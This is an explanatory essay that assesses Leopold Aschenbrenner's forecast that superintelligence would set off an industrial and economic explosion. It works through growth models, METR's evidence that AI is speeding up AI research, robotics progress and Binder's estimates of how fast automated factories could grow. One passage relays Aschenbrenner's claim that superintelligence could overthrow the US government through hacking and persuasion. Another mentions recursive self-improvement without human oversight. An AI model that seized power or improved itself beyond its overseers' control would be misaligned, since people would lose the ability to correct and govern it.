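# Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence would cause an industrial and economic explosion

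## What Aschenbrenner claimed

*Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* is a 165-page essay on the future of artificial intelligence that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He forecast that machines far more capable than people would probably exist by the end of the decade. They would then speed up every science, automate the factories, raise economic growth to 30% a year or more, and give whoever controlled them an overwhelming military advantage. The economic part of the forecast is known as an industrial explosion, a rapid rise in physical production as automated factories and robots build more of themselves.

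Aschenbrenner, a German born in 2001 or 2002, graduated from Columbia University at nineteen with a degree in economics and mathematics-statistics. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than humans. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak, but he disputes its account. After the essay came out, he founded Situational Awareness LP, an investment fund that bet on the essay's thesis. The fund held about $45 billion at its peak in July 2026 and lost about $35 billion that same month, when AI infrastructure investments fell sharply and its borrowing magnified the losses. The fund's results are poor evidence for or against a forecast about the 2030s.

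Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the cognitive work people do, which for Aschenbrenner includes the work of an AI researcher. Superintelligence is AI vastly more capable than humans at cognitive work. He expects AGI to lead to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI doing AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good described this idea in 1965, writing that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, which would make it "the last invention that man need ever make".

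### From AGI to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner's argument starts with the job of an AI researcher, who reads papers, thinks up experiments, runs them on a computer and interprets the results. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he expects AI to be able to do this job before most others because none of it requires a robot or a chemistry lab. He thinks AI could match or surpass the best human researchers by the end of 2027.

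Software can be copied, so one automated researcher would soon become many. Aschenbrenner supposes that by then AI companies will run the equivalent of tens of millions of Nvidia A100 chips, each costing about $1 an hour. At OpenAI's 2024 prices, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, the word fragments in which a language model writes. Together the chips would produce roughly a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, that output equals the thinking of nearly 200 million people, or about 100 million if half the chips are set aside for experiments. He offers the figure as a plausibility check and does not rely on its exact size. He also expects each copy to run at ten and later a hundred times human speed.

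The automated researchers would work on algorithmic progress, getting the same capability out of less computation. Aschenbrenner estimates the existing trend at half an order of magnitude a year, roughly a threefold gain, which adds up to five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000, over a decade. He argues that the automated researchers could make that decade of progress in a year or less. He estimates that a gain of the same size separated GPT-2 from GPT-4, and compares that step to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-schooler. The new gain would start from systems already as good as expert researchers.

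Aschenbrenner claims a tenfold speed-up from roughly a million times more research effort, and most of his concessions are reasons the speed-up would be so much smaller than the increase in effort. He takes limited computing power for experiments most seriously, since the automated researchers would have no more of it than human researchers did. He answers that they would use it at least ten times better, by testing ideas at small scale, avoiding bugs and predicting results before running anything. Colleagues at AI labs told him that most projects could use three to ten times less computation just by being more careful. His friend James Bradbury objected that tens of thousands of academics already study machine learning but add little to progress at the frontier, presumably because they lack the computers. Aschenbrenner replies that most of them worked on other things until recently and never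 saw the labs' accumulated know-how. That is fair, but academics lacked both the computers and the know-how, so we can't tell from their example which shortage held them back.

Aschenbrenner also addresses the worry that ideas get harder to find. He asks whether each tenfold improvement in algorithms makes the next one more or less than ten times as hard. On his trend, algorithms improved a hundredfold in four years while research effort at a leading lab grew perhaps tenfold. If a hundredfold improvement also lets a lab run a hundred times as many automated researchers, and the next hundredfold needs only ten times as many, progress can sustain itself. He admits that the calculation is rough. It also leaves out the growth in computing power for experiments over the same four years, which he elsewhere treats as the second input to research, so some of the progress it attributes to researchers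 may have come from more computing power.

He allows that the last tenth of a researcher's job may resist automation for a while, and for that case he gives a slower timetable:

- In 2026 or 2027, AI does most of an engineer's work, with blind spots, and speeds up research by 1.5 to 2 times.
- In 2027 or 2028, it automates more than 90% of research, and progress runs at three times the old pace or better.
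- In 2028 or 2029, the pace passes ten times, and superintelligence follows.

Without the delay, Aschenbrenner expects AGI in 2027 and superintelligence in 2028. On either schedule, the effects outside the laboratory come mainly in the 2030s. Superintelligent systems first finish automating cognitive work. They then solve robotics, which he regards as mostly a software problem, and factories move from using human workers directed by AI to using only robots. Research in other fields makes a century's worth of progress in years, including the development of new kinds of weapons.

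### The growth claim

Aschenbrenner writes that economic growth rates could reach "30%/year and beyond, quite possibly multiple doublings a year". He contrasts this with a rise from 2% to 2.5%, which an ordinary good technology might bring. He describes a new growth regime, comparable to the Industrial Revolution, and borrows a table from the economist Robin Hanson in which each past regime doubled the world economy faster than the one before.

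Growth rates this high are easier to grasp as doubling times. An economy growing at a yearly rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Output after ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 times the starting level |
| 2.5% | 28 years | 1.3 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times |
| 100% (one doubling a year) | 1 year | about 1,000 times |
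| 300% (two doublings a year) | 6 months | about 1 million times |

The sentence therefore covers a very wide range of annual growth rates, from 30% to "multiple doublings", which means at least 300%. Evidence for the low end may not support the high end. A decade at 30% would produce about as much growth as 130 years at 2%, while a decade at 300% would multiply output about a millionfold. Aschenbrenner does not say how long the fastest rates would last, and they make more sense as a short burst than as a sustained rate.

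He also hedges the growth figures. He writes that growth "could" reach these rates, and he calls the error bars on what superintelligence would do across science and the economy "extremely large". Robotics might delay this growth by a few years, because someone has to solve the software, test machines in the physical world, which is slower than simulation, and build the first robots before robots can build the rest. Regulation might require lawyers and doctors to be human, people might prefer human nannies, and the public might resist the spread of robot factories, all of which would hold down measured GDP. He is more confident in predicting an industrial explosion wherever people remove such barriers, and he thinks military competition could force them to do so for weapons production. His claim is therefore compatible with national accounts showing modest growth for some time while one sector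 doubles every few months.

### What depends on superintelligence

Aschenbrenner bases his growth forecast on very fast technological progress and the ability to automate all human labour. The second does not require superintelligence. In his footnote on factories that build factories, the obstacle today is a fixed supply of workers, and machines that could do the workers' jobs would remove it even if they were no smarter than the workers. That argument requires full automation, meaning that machines can do every task production needs, so output no longer depends on human labour.

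Superintelligence mainly affects the timing in this part of the argument, because Aschenbrenner expects it to solve robotics within a few years. If AI research sped up for a while and then stalled near human level, ordinary engineering could still achieve full automation, and the case for explosive production would still hold, but for a later date. If superintelligence arrived without good robots, however, construction, mining and nursing would still need people, and factories would not multiply on their own.

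His other claims do depend on AI well beyond human ability. For example, he claims that superintelligence could do a century of research in a few years, invent weapons that nobody can yet imagine, and overthrow the US government. He thinks it might overthrow the government even without robots, by hacking and persuasion.

### The first link in December 2026

The best outside evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, examining internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that the company was improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. The models had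 made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

The doubling is a best estimate, and the true figure could be well above or below it. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when the comparison includes models from other companies. Much of the signal also comes from models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. Outsiders cannot check the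 strongest part of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Some acceleration is still likely on this record, and AI is probably a large part of the reason.

A doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger boost to researchers' labour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates that boost in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capability grows through better algorithms and more computing power, so if computing power kept to its old trend, algorithms must have improved some two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, in a Cobb-Douglas relation, the boost to labour is the square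 of the boost to algorithms, or four to nine times. Ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so she estimates about ten times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve. Counts of code also suggest a large boost but deserve less weight. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

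Aschenbrenner's tenfold speed-up is cautious compared with what Cotra's square rule implies. Under that rule, a millionfold increase in research labour would at first make algorithmic progress a thousand times faster with no extra computers, which is a hundred times the speed-up he claims. But the rule may not hold so far outside the range in which anyone has observed it, and it would fail if there were a hard shortage of computing power for experiments.

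The twofold to threefold gain in algorithms is on schedule or a little ahead by Aschenbrenner's slower timetable. The description of the work fits his first stage better than his second. METR's understanding, as Chan and Huamani quote it, is that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers spoke of "signs of life". METR found no bottleneck holding progress back. Mowshowitz relays an extrapolation that the writer Benjamin Todd made from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. That is near Aschenbrenner's original date, but it extends a short and steep trend.

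In METR's capability update of November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. On December 4 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that labs must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), picked out three unreleased models on his charts. The newest, from November, was well above the best Claude model then public. The outlet also relayed a statement by Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train.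 Gains of this size on so little computing power fit Aschenbrenner's view that people underrate algorithms, but they don't show how much of the algorithmic work AI did.

These measurements all concern AI research, and none shows an increase in world output. METR based its estimate on benchmark scores at one company, for tasks with clear answers. Aschenbrenner put AI research first in his chain of events because it needs no robots and no change in the wider economy. It can therefore advance rapidly while economic growth stays near its usual rate. He expected this, writing that during the intelligence explosion people "may well still be getting haircuts normally".

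## Why growth models explode when labour is automated

Aschenbrenner writes that growth of 30% a year or more "follows fairly straightforwardly from economists' models of economic growth". Most standard models do predict that growth rises sharply once machines can replace workers. How far it rises depends on how much of its output the economy reinvests and on how much machines produce relative to their cost. Economists have to supply both numbers from outside the model, and ordinary values do not give 30%.

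### The fixed supply of workers

Factories cannot multiply freely today because, as Aschenbrenner notes in footnote 12 of *Situational Awareness*, the supply of workers is fixed. Each extra machine therefore adds less than the one before. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives the example of handing out laptops. At first people get more work done, but eventually there is nobody left to use another.

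Economists often write this as

*Y* = *K*<sup>a</sup>(*AL*)<sup>1−a</sup>

where *Y* is yearly output, *K* is capital, *L* is the number of workers and *A* is technology that makes each worker more productive. The exponent *a* is about one third. If *A* and *L* stay fixed, doubling the capital raises output by only 26%, and four times the capital gives 1.6 times the output. Wear and tear, however, grows in step with the capital. If *s* is the share of output reinvested and *d* is the share of capital that wears out each year, capital grows at the rate *sY*/*K* − *d*. As *K* rises, *Y*/*K* falls, until new investment only replaces what has worn out.

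Suppose capital is worth 2.5 times a year's output and 5% of it wears out each year. Reinvesting 20% of output adds 8% to the capital stock, so capital grows at 3% after wear. The economy can keep this up if *AL* also grows at 3%. If people reinvested 50% instead, capital would at first grow at 15% a year. But capital would then be growing faster than *AL*, and its growth would fall back to 3% as it approached 6.25 times output. Output would end up about 58% above its old path, a large but one-time gain.

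### Full automation

Under full automation, workers drop out of the equation and output becomes *Y* = *BK*, where *B* is the value that a unit of capital produces in a year. Doubling the machines now doubles output, so the economy grows at *sB* − *d* and does not slow down as capital accumulates. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of this literature, uses the same equation and interprets *B* as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year.

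With capital still at 2.5 times output, *B* is 0.4. Reinvesting 20% of output gives 3% growth, as before. Reinvesting 50% gives 15%, and this time the growth lasts. Growth of 30% requires reinvesting about 88%, which leaves 12% of output for people and governments to consume. Davidson defines explosive growth as growth of world output above 30% a year, so full automation alone is not enough to cause it. Reinvestment also has to rise, or machines have to produce more relative to their cost.

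| Share of output reinvested | Growth if *B* = 0.4 | Growth if *B* = 0.7 | Growth if *B* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 9% | 25% |
| 50% | 15% | 30% | 70% |
| 88% | 30% | 57% | 127% |
| 100% | 35% | 65% | 145% |

Aschenbrenner's "multiple doublings a year" would require machines to be far more productive. *B* would have to be about 3 for output to double twice a year with half of it reinvested, even if every new machine started work immediately.

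*B* depends heavily on the price of a machine worker. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate that an economy like that of the United States could grow at 30% with no improvement in technology if that price were at most $150,000 multiplied by *s*<sup>10/7</sup>. They estimate the price at about $15,000, based on the cost of AI chips and a guess that the human brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At that price, a reinvestment rate *s* of 20%, which is normal for a Western country, is enough. This corresponds to a *B* of about 1.5 in the simpler model.

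The $15,000 covers computing but not a robot body. Erdil and Besiroglu put a typical industrial robot at around $100,000, and if a complete machine worker cost that much, their formula would lower *B* back to 0.4. They also treat wear as negligible. If chips and other capital lost 30% of their value each year, the required reinvestment would double to 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached. If the brain estimate were ten times higher, the economy would have to reinvest everything. But they expect computing prices to halve roughly every 2.5 years, robots should get cheaper as factories make more of them, and many jobs need no robot. The case for 30% growth is much stronger if robots are cheap, which we can't determine from growth theory.

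Automation could also raise or lower the share of income that is reinvested. Trammell and Korinek point out that it would shift income from wage earners to owners of capital, who tend to save more. But it could also shift income to retired owners who want to spend it. Higher returns on investment encourage some people to save more and let others reach their savings goals while saving less.

In the models that Trammell and Korinek review, enough capital can keep output growing with a fixed number of workers, even if machines are imperfect replacements for people. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily more of one makes up for less of the other, usually only has to exceed one. Current estimates put it at one or below, so a value above one would be a break with the past. This could happen without a sudden leap in AI, because if machines that can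 do all work are possible at any price, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying.

Trammell and Korinek also consider an economy in which machines can build machines but producing consumer goods still requires people. Capital can then grow explosively while consumption lags. If capital has an exponent of one third in the production of consumer goods, 30% growth in capital gives 10% growth in consumption. This fits Aschenbrenner's suggestion that weapons production might grow rapidly while the rest of the economy grows more slowly.

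### Automated research

So far we have assumed that technology stays fixed. If research also raises *B* each year, the growth rate rises. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that double in number in the first year and triple in the second.

The standard equation for research is

*dQ*/*dt* = *qR*<sup>λ</sup>*Q*<sup>φ</sup>

where *Q* is the level of technology, here a multiplier on all output, *R* is research effort and *q* is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below one because researchers duplicate each other's work and some experiments have to wait for others. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. Dividing both sides by *Q* gives the growth rate of technology, *qR*<sup>λ</sup>*Q*<sup>φ−1</sup>. If φ is below one, the same research effort produces a smaller percentage improvement as technology advances. Economists describe this by saying that ideas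 get harder to find. One likely reason is that researchers make the easiest discoveries first. The main evidence is that the number of researchers has grown enormously over the past century while technology has advanced at a roughly constant rate.

The ratio of λ to 1 − φ measures the returns to research. Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors estimated it at about one third for the US economy. At that value, each time technology doubles, research must increase eightfold to keep technology growing at the same rate.

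The number of human researchers can't grow eightfold every time technology doubles, but the number of automated researchers might, because a richer economy can buy more of them. Whether it can buy enough depends on whether production still needs people. If it does, doubling *Q* multiplies output by about 2.8 once capital has adjusted. The research budget grows by the same factor, well short of eight, so progress slows. If machines do the production too, capital and the research budget keep doubling even without new ideas. Technology then keeps advancing however steeply ideas get harder to find, as long as φ and λ stay constant, and each advance makes capital grow faster.

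Trammell and Korinek and Erdil and Besiroglu arrive at the same condition for this runaway growth when machines do the research:

λ/(1 − φ) + *a* > 1

With both terms at one third, the sum is two thirds and growth does not explode. Full automation of production raises *a* to one, and the condition then holds for any positive return to research. A fixed supply of land and other natural resources would lower *a* slightly, but Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to natural resources below 5%, and an *a* of 0.95 still meets the condition easily.

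That small resource share matters more if research stays slow. With *a* at 0.95 and technology improving by a steady 1% a year, output growth would settle at 20% a year, compared with 1.5% when *a* is one third. Even 20% is below the threshold for explosive growth. Resources might also limit growth more than their present share suggests, since Trammell and Korinek expect that share to rise if other inputs can't easily replace them.

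Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth under a wide range of assumptions. They are much less sure about automating research alone. Using Bloom's estimate, automating research would raise the long-run growth rate of technology only from a third to a half of the population growth rate. It could still cause a large temporary burst of growth. They calculate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as efficient as the brain, which is roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity had been doubling every ten months. The burst could also speed up the development of machines that automate production.

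Research alone might be enough for runaway growth if returns in computing stay far above the average. Trammell and Korinek report a ratio of about five for semiconductors, assuming the industry gained nothing from research elsewhere, and above one for AI software. But useful research may also need data from the wider economy, and some experiments can't run in parallel. Either limit could stop the acceleration, even with an unlimited number of virtual scientists.

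*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models several research sectors whose discoveries speed up one another. Better software helps chip designers, for example, and better chips help software researchers. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. If these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns, growth becomes explosive, which in this paper means that the growth rate keeps rising, whether or not it has passed 30%. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead within six years to a singularity, a date at which growth in the model becomes infinite.

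This result makes Aschenbrenner's order of events more plausible, because a little automation outside software has a large effect. But it depends on recent returns to AI research continuing far beyond the range in which anyone has measured them. An earlier piece, Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, estimates the chance that each of three of the loops could sustain accelerating AI progress by itself, at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These estimates concern AI progress rather than world output, and they are not independent support, because the piece draws on mathematical work by two of the same researchers.

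Some economists who expect very fast growth doubt that research will be its main source. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett (2025) argue that AI company leaders such as Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis put too much emphasis on scientific discovery. They expect more value from AI doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy. One of their reasons, as summarised in *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, is that research and development accounts for only about 20% of past growth in labour productivity. They disagree with Aschenbrenner about how AI will speed up growth, not about what it will be able to do. One of the two wrote in a LessWrong discussion of the essay that he expects AI eventually to match people at virtually everything.

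The models give good support to Erdil and Barnett's view of where growth comes from, since automated production accounts for most of the growth in them. The models give less support to their view of the order of events, because a short period of automated research could add little to output directly and still determine when robots become good enough to replace workers.

### Odds and objections

Davidson wrote his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, to check whether economics ruled out the growth that some of its staff expected from AI, and concluded that it did not. He put the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would be developed this century above 30%, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth above one third. Together, these estimates imply a more than 10% chance of AI causing explosive growth by 2100.

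Erdil and Besiroglu use nearly the same threshold, requiring world output to exceed its previous peak by 30% within a year, which excludes a rebound from a disaster. They consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AGI arrives this century, and they call odds below 20% unreasonably low. Both estimates leave substantial doubt that AGI would cause explosive growth, and both allow many more decades for it than Aschenbrenner does.

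Most economists appear to be more sceptical still. In a survey that Davidson cites, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth per person would average below 5% a year to 2100. But the organisers showed them only twentieth-century growth rates and did not ask about advanced AI.

Erdil and Besiroglu rate each of nine objections "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth. Even so, if each independently had a 10% chance of preventing it, the chance of explosive growth would be only 39%. They reply that the objections are correlated. For instance, if AI is very good at solving problems, it will probably get around several bottlenecks at once.

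They take regulation seriously because the first powerful systems will need large, visible data centres. But they doubt that governments would hold back such a valuable technology for decades. Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, and smugglers took the technology abroad anyway. The comparison is imperfect, since Britain was trying to keep its technology from rivals rather than stop its own factories from using it.

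Physical resources would allow much more growth. Cities and other built-up land cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and the sun supplies Earth with at least about a thousand times the energy people use. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that output could grow at least a hundredfold before such limits stopped it, which would take about 18 years at 30% a year. Resource limits therefore don't rule out explosive growth, but mines and power stations might still take too long to build. Among large economies, China has grown fastest, averaging 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018 while catching up with richer countries.

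Automation might also arrive too slowly to cause explosive growth. A 10,000-fold increase in output spread evenly over 80 years is growth of only 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think most of the increase would come near the end, as machines take over the last tasks limiting output. They also argue that partial automation could be enough for explosive growth for a while. If machines could do 90% of tasks in unlimited amounts and people moved to the other 10%, output would rise a hundredfold at an elasticity of substitution of one half. With 75% of tasks automated and an elasticity of one third, output would rise only eightfold. Both figures are upper limits, because no economy could supply unlimited amounts of anything.

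Economic statistics show little sign of an approaching takeoff. In 2021, Davidson thought the absence of such signs was a reason to doubt explosive growth within the next couple of decades, which would include most of Aschenbrenner's period. Trammell and Korinek found no clear signs in data up to 2025 either, including in the supply chains for robots and computers. They add that if automated research sets off the acceleration, such data might give almost no warning. That is a fair point, but it also makes the theory hard to test in advance.

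### Hanson's growth modes

Aschenbrenner's historical argument relies on Hanson's table of past growth regimes. The first three columns below are from *Situational Awareness*, and the last two follow from them.

| Growth mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings before the next mode (or by 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2,000,000 BC | 230,000 years | – | 9 |
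| Farming | 4700 BC | 860 years | 267 times | 7 |
| Science and commerce | 1730 | 58 years | 15 times | 3 |
| Industry | 1903 | 15 years | 4 times | 8 |

At 30% a year, the economy would double nearly six times as fast as in the industrial mode. Two of the three past transitions brought larger speed-ups. If the next one matched the smallest, the economy would double every 3.9 years, or grow by about 20% a year. If it matched the middle one, the economy would double every year, and if it matched the largest, every three weeks. The speed-ups have been shrinking, and if that pattern continued, the next would be less than fourfold.

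Three transitions are too few to predict which of these to expect, or whether there will be another. The earliest figures are also rough guesses about periods with no economic records. But the table does show that growth has risen far above its previous range before. Davidson answers people who dismiss 30% growth as unprecedented by pointing out that 3% was once unprecedented too.

The more recent record does not show growth accelerating. Output per person in the United States has grown at about 2% a year for some 150 years, even as electricity, cars, aircraft and computers were introduced. The world economy now grows at about 3% a year, so it doubles in roughly 23 years, more slowly than Hanson's figure for the industrial mode.

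Davidson explains both records with the same mechanism. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This feedback stopped from about 1880, as people in richer countries began having fewer children as they grew wealthier. Machines that could replace workers would restore it, because more output would again mean more labour. This account fits the evidence well, but so does a single jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution, which gives no particular reason to expect another. Even if the mechanism is right, the historical trend is a poor guide to when growth would explode. David Roodman fitted a curve to world output since 10,000 BC that reaches infinity in 2047, but models of this kind predict faster growth since 1960 than actually occurred.

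## How fast robot factories could multiply, and what military advantage would follow

Full automation requires machines that can dig, weld, wire and assemble. Aschenbrenner thinks the lack of such machines will delay an industrial explosion by a few years at most. In *Situational Awareness* he argues that the hardware is nearly good enough and that the missing part is software, though he once shared the common view that robotics would hold AI back.

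### Robotics as a machine-learning problem

Language models could learn from the text of the internet, but no comparable record exists of robots moving things. Aschenbrenner expects researchers to get around this by starting with models already trained on images and text, then training them further in simulation and by trial and error. If people haven't solved the problem before AGI arrives, he expects hundreds of millions of AIs doing research to solve it.

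*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) supports the claim about hardware. Binder, a physicist by training who works at Coefficient Giving, points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld using hooks with two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. If such simple tools can do skilled work under human control, they should be able to do it under equally good AI control. But these examples don't show that a cheap machine can work for years without breaking, which a robot factory would need.

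Robot software has improved quickly. The start-up Physical Intelligence taught its π0.7 model to fold clothes on small, hobby-grade arms, and the model then did so on two industrial arms for which it had seen no folding demonstrations, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). In November Google DeepMind introduced a model that turns images and instructions into movement. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) calls it the company's most capable. Humanoid robots running it succeeded 96% of the time in a factory trial of 200 tasks, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Gemini Robotics 2.5 de Google atteint 96 % lors d'un essai* (2026), a machine-written summary. That is impressive for a trial, but at that rate a robot handling one part a minute would still fail more than twice an hour.

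Tesla's experience counts against Aschenbrenner's optimism about hardware. Lambert (2026) relays a report that the company was building several hundred Optimus humanoids a week in August (*Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*). Most went to testing, training and data collection. The few at work in Tesla's factories did specific, programmed tasks under supervision. In October Elon Musk said the robot's AI, mechanical design and durability all still needed work (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). The fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects yet survive constant wear, and they can't heal as skin does. Tesla also lacks data, so it plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks. Musk expects large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach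 Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*).

Aschenbrenner was right about the shortage of data, but he seems to have underestimated the hardware problem. Superintelligent engineers could probably design better robot hands, but they would still have to run the hands for months to find out how long they last. A delay of a few years remains plausible, and it would be longer if engineers had to wear out several generations of hands in testing.

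Humanoid robot production is growing fast from a small base. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) cites the research firm IDC's count of nearly 25,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, up 432% in a year, with 95% of the market in China. Other counts vary widely. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives figures from 19,100 to more than 30,000, while *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports an industry body's count of over 40,000 for China alone. Prices have fallen sharply, according to *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (China Daily, 2026). Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-size one. But *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (Li, 2026) warns that production has outrun proven demand, because the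 robots have not yet been shown to work reliably and cheaply enough.

Industrial robots of all kinds are multiplying much more slowly. The number in use rose 9% in 2025 to 5 million, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. At that rate, the number would double every eight years.

### Binder's calculation

Binder calculates how fast an economy using the production methods of 2017 could grow if robots became good enough to replace workers. He starts with input-output tables, which are official accounts of what each industry buys from every other. The American tables cover about 400 industries and show, for example, how much ore, coal and electricity goes into a dollar's worth of steel. Other official data give the equipment and buildings each industry needs per dollar of output, and how quickly they wear out. Equipment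 typically loses 10% to 20% of its value a year, and structures 2% to 4%.

He then replaces the workers with robots and data centres, which do the computing for both the robots and office work. In his central case, a robot body costs $30,000 and, working around the clock, does the work of about four full-time employees. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply. On a mid-range estimate of the brain's computing power, one server could do the mental work of about 130 workers. Each industry buys robots and computing in proportion to the wages it used to pay.

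The economy can now make everything it needs, including its workforce. Binder looks for the mix of industries that can all grow together at the highest possible rate. This is the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests everything it produces. In symbols,

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

where *x* lists the output of each industry and *g* is the growth rate. The tables *A*, *D* and *K* give the materials, replacement of worn-out capital, and total capital that each industry needs per unit of output. All output therefore goes into materials, replacements or new capital.

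With only one good, the equation becomes

*g* = (1 − inputs − depreciation) / capital per unit of output

Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses 50 cents of materials and 10 cents of wear, and requires 80 cents of machines and buildings. That leaves 40 cents to invest, so the growth rate *g* is 0.40/0.80, or 0.5 a year. Because growth compounds continuously, output rises by 65% in a year and doubles in 0.69/*g* years, here about 17 months.

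Longer working hours raise the rate. If the same plant ran 25% longer each week and wore out no faster, each dollar of output would need 64 cents of capital and 8 cents of wear, and *g* would rise to 0.66. At Binder's prices, replacing 30 cents of wages with robots and chips takes about 5 cents of extra capital, which lowers *g* slightly, from 0.5 to 0.47. At ten times those prices, *g* would fall to 0.32. In Binder's full model, with plants working their present hours, a tenfold rise in these costs lengthens the doubling time from about 15 months to just over two years, so his claim that it would not significantly affect growth seems too strong.

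Construction delays also matter more in a fast-growing economy, because capital tied up in a half-built factory could have been multiplying elsewhere. In the one-good example, a six-month wait lowers *g* from 0.5 to 0.41, and a two-year wait lowers it to 0.28. Binder assumes average waits of one month for equipment and six months for structures, which corresponds to about a year of building for structures because materials arrive throughout the work. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

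To account for depletion, he doubles the capital that mining requires. Poorer ores have little effect on growth because mining is only about 1% of output. Oil is a more serious limit, because growing the economy fourfold would use most of the oil that remains. An economy that switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs would take closer to two years than one to double.

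His main results, which allow for delays and depletion, depend on how intensively machines work and how much people consume. The first column assumes that plants run for the hours they could sustain in a national emergency, and the second assumes that they run with no downtime.

| Use of output | Emergency hours | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| All reinvested | *g* = 0.59, doubling in 14 months | *g* = 0.95, doubling in 9 months |
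| Part consumed | *g* = 0.32, doubling in 26 months | *g* = 0.57, doubling in 15 months |

In the second row, people weigh consumption now against more consumption later, and the economy reinvests a little over half of what it could. The slowest case grows 38% a year, above the 30% that Aschenbrenner forecasts. The fastest grows about 160% a year, below his "multiple doublings" a year, which would need a *g* of at least 1.39.

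Binder thinks redesigned production could raise *g* to between 1 and 2 without new inventions, if all output is reinvested. Firms would no longer need offices, could build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and return to older methods that used more labour and less equipment. Reaching the upper part of this range, which includes two doublings a year, depends on several uncertain effects. Sustaining several doublings a year while people also consume some of the output would almost certainly require new technology.

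### The first few years

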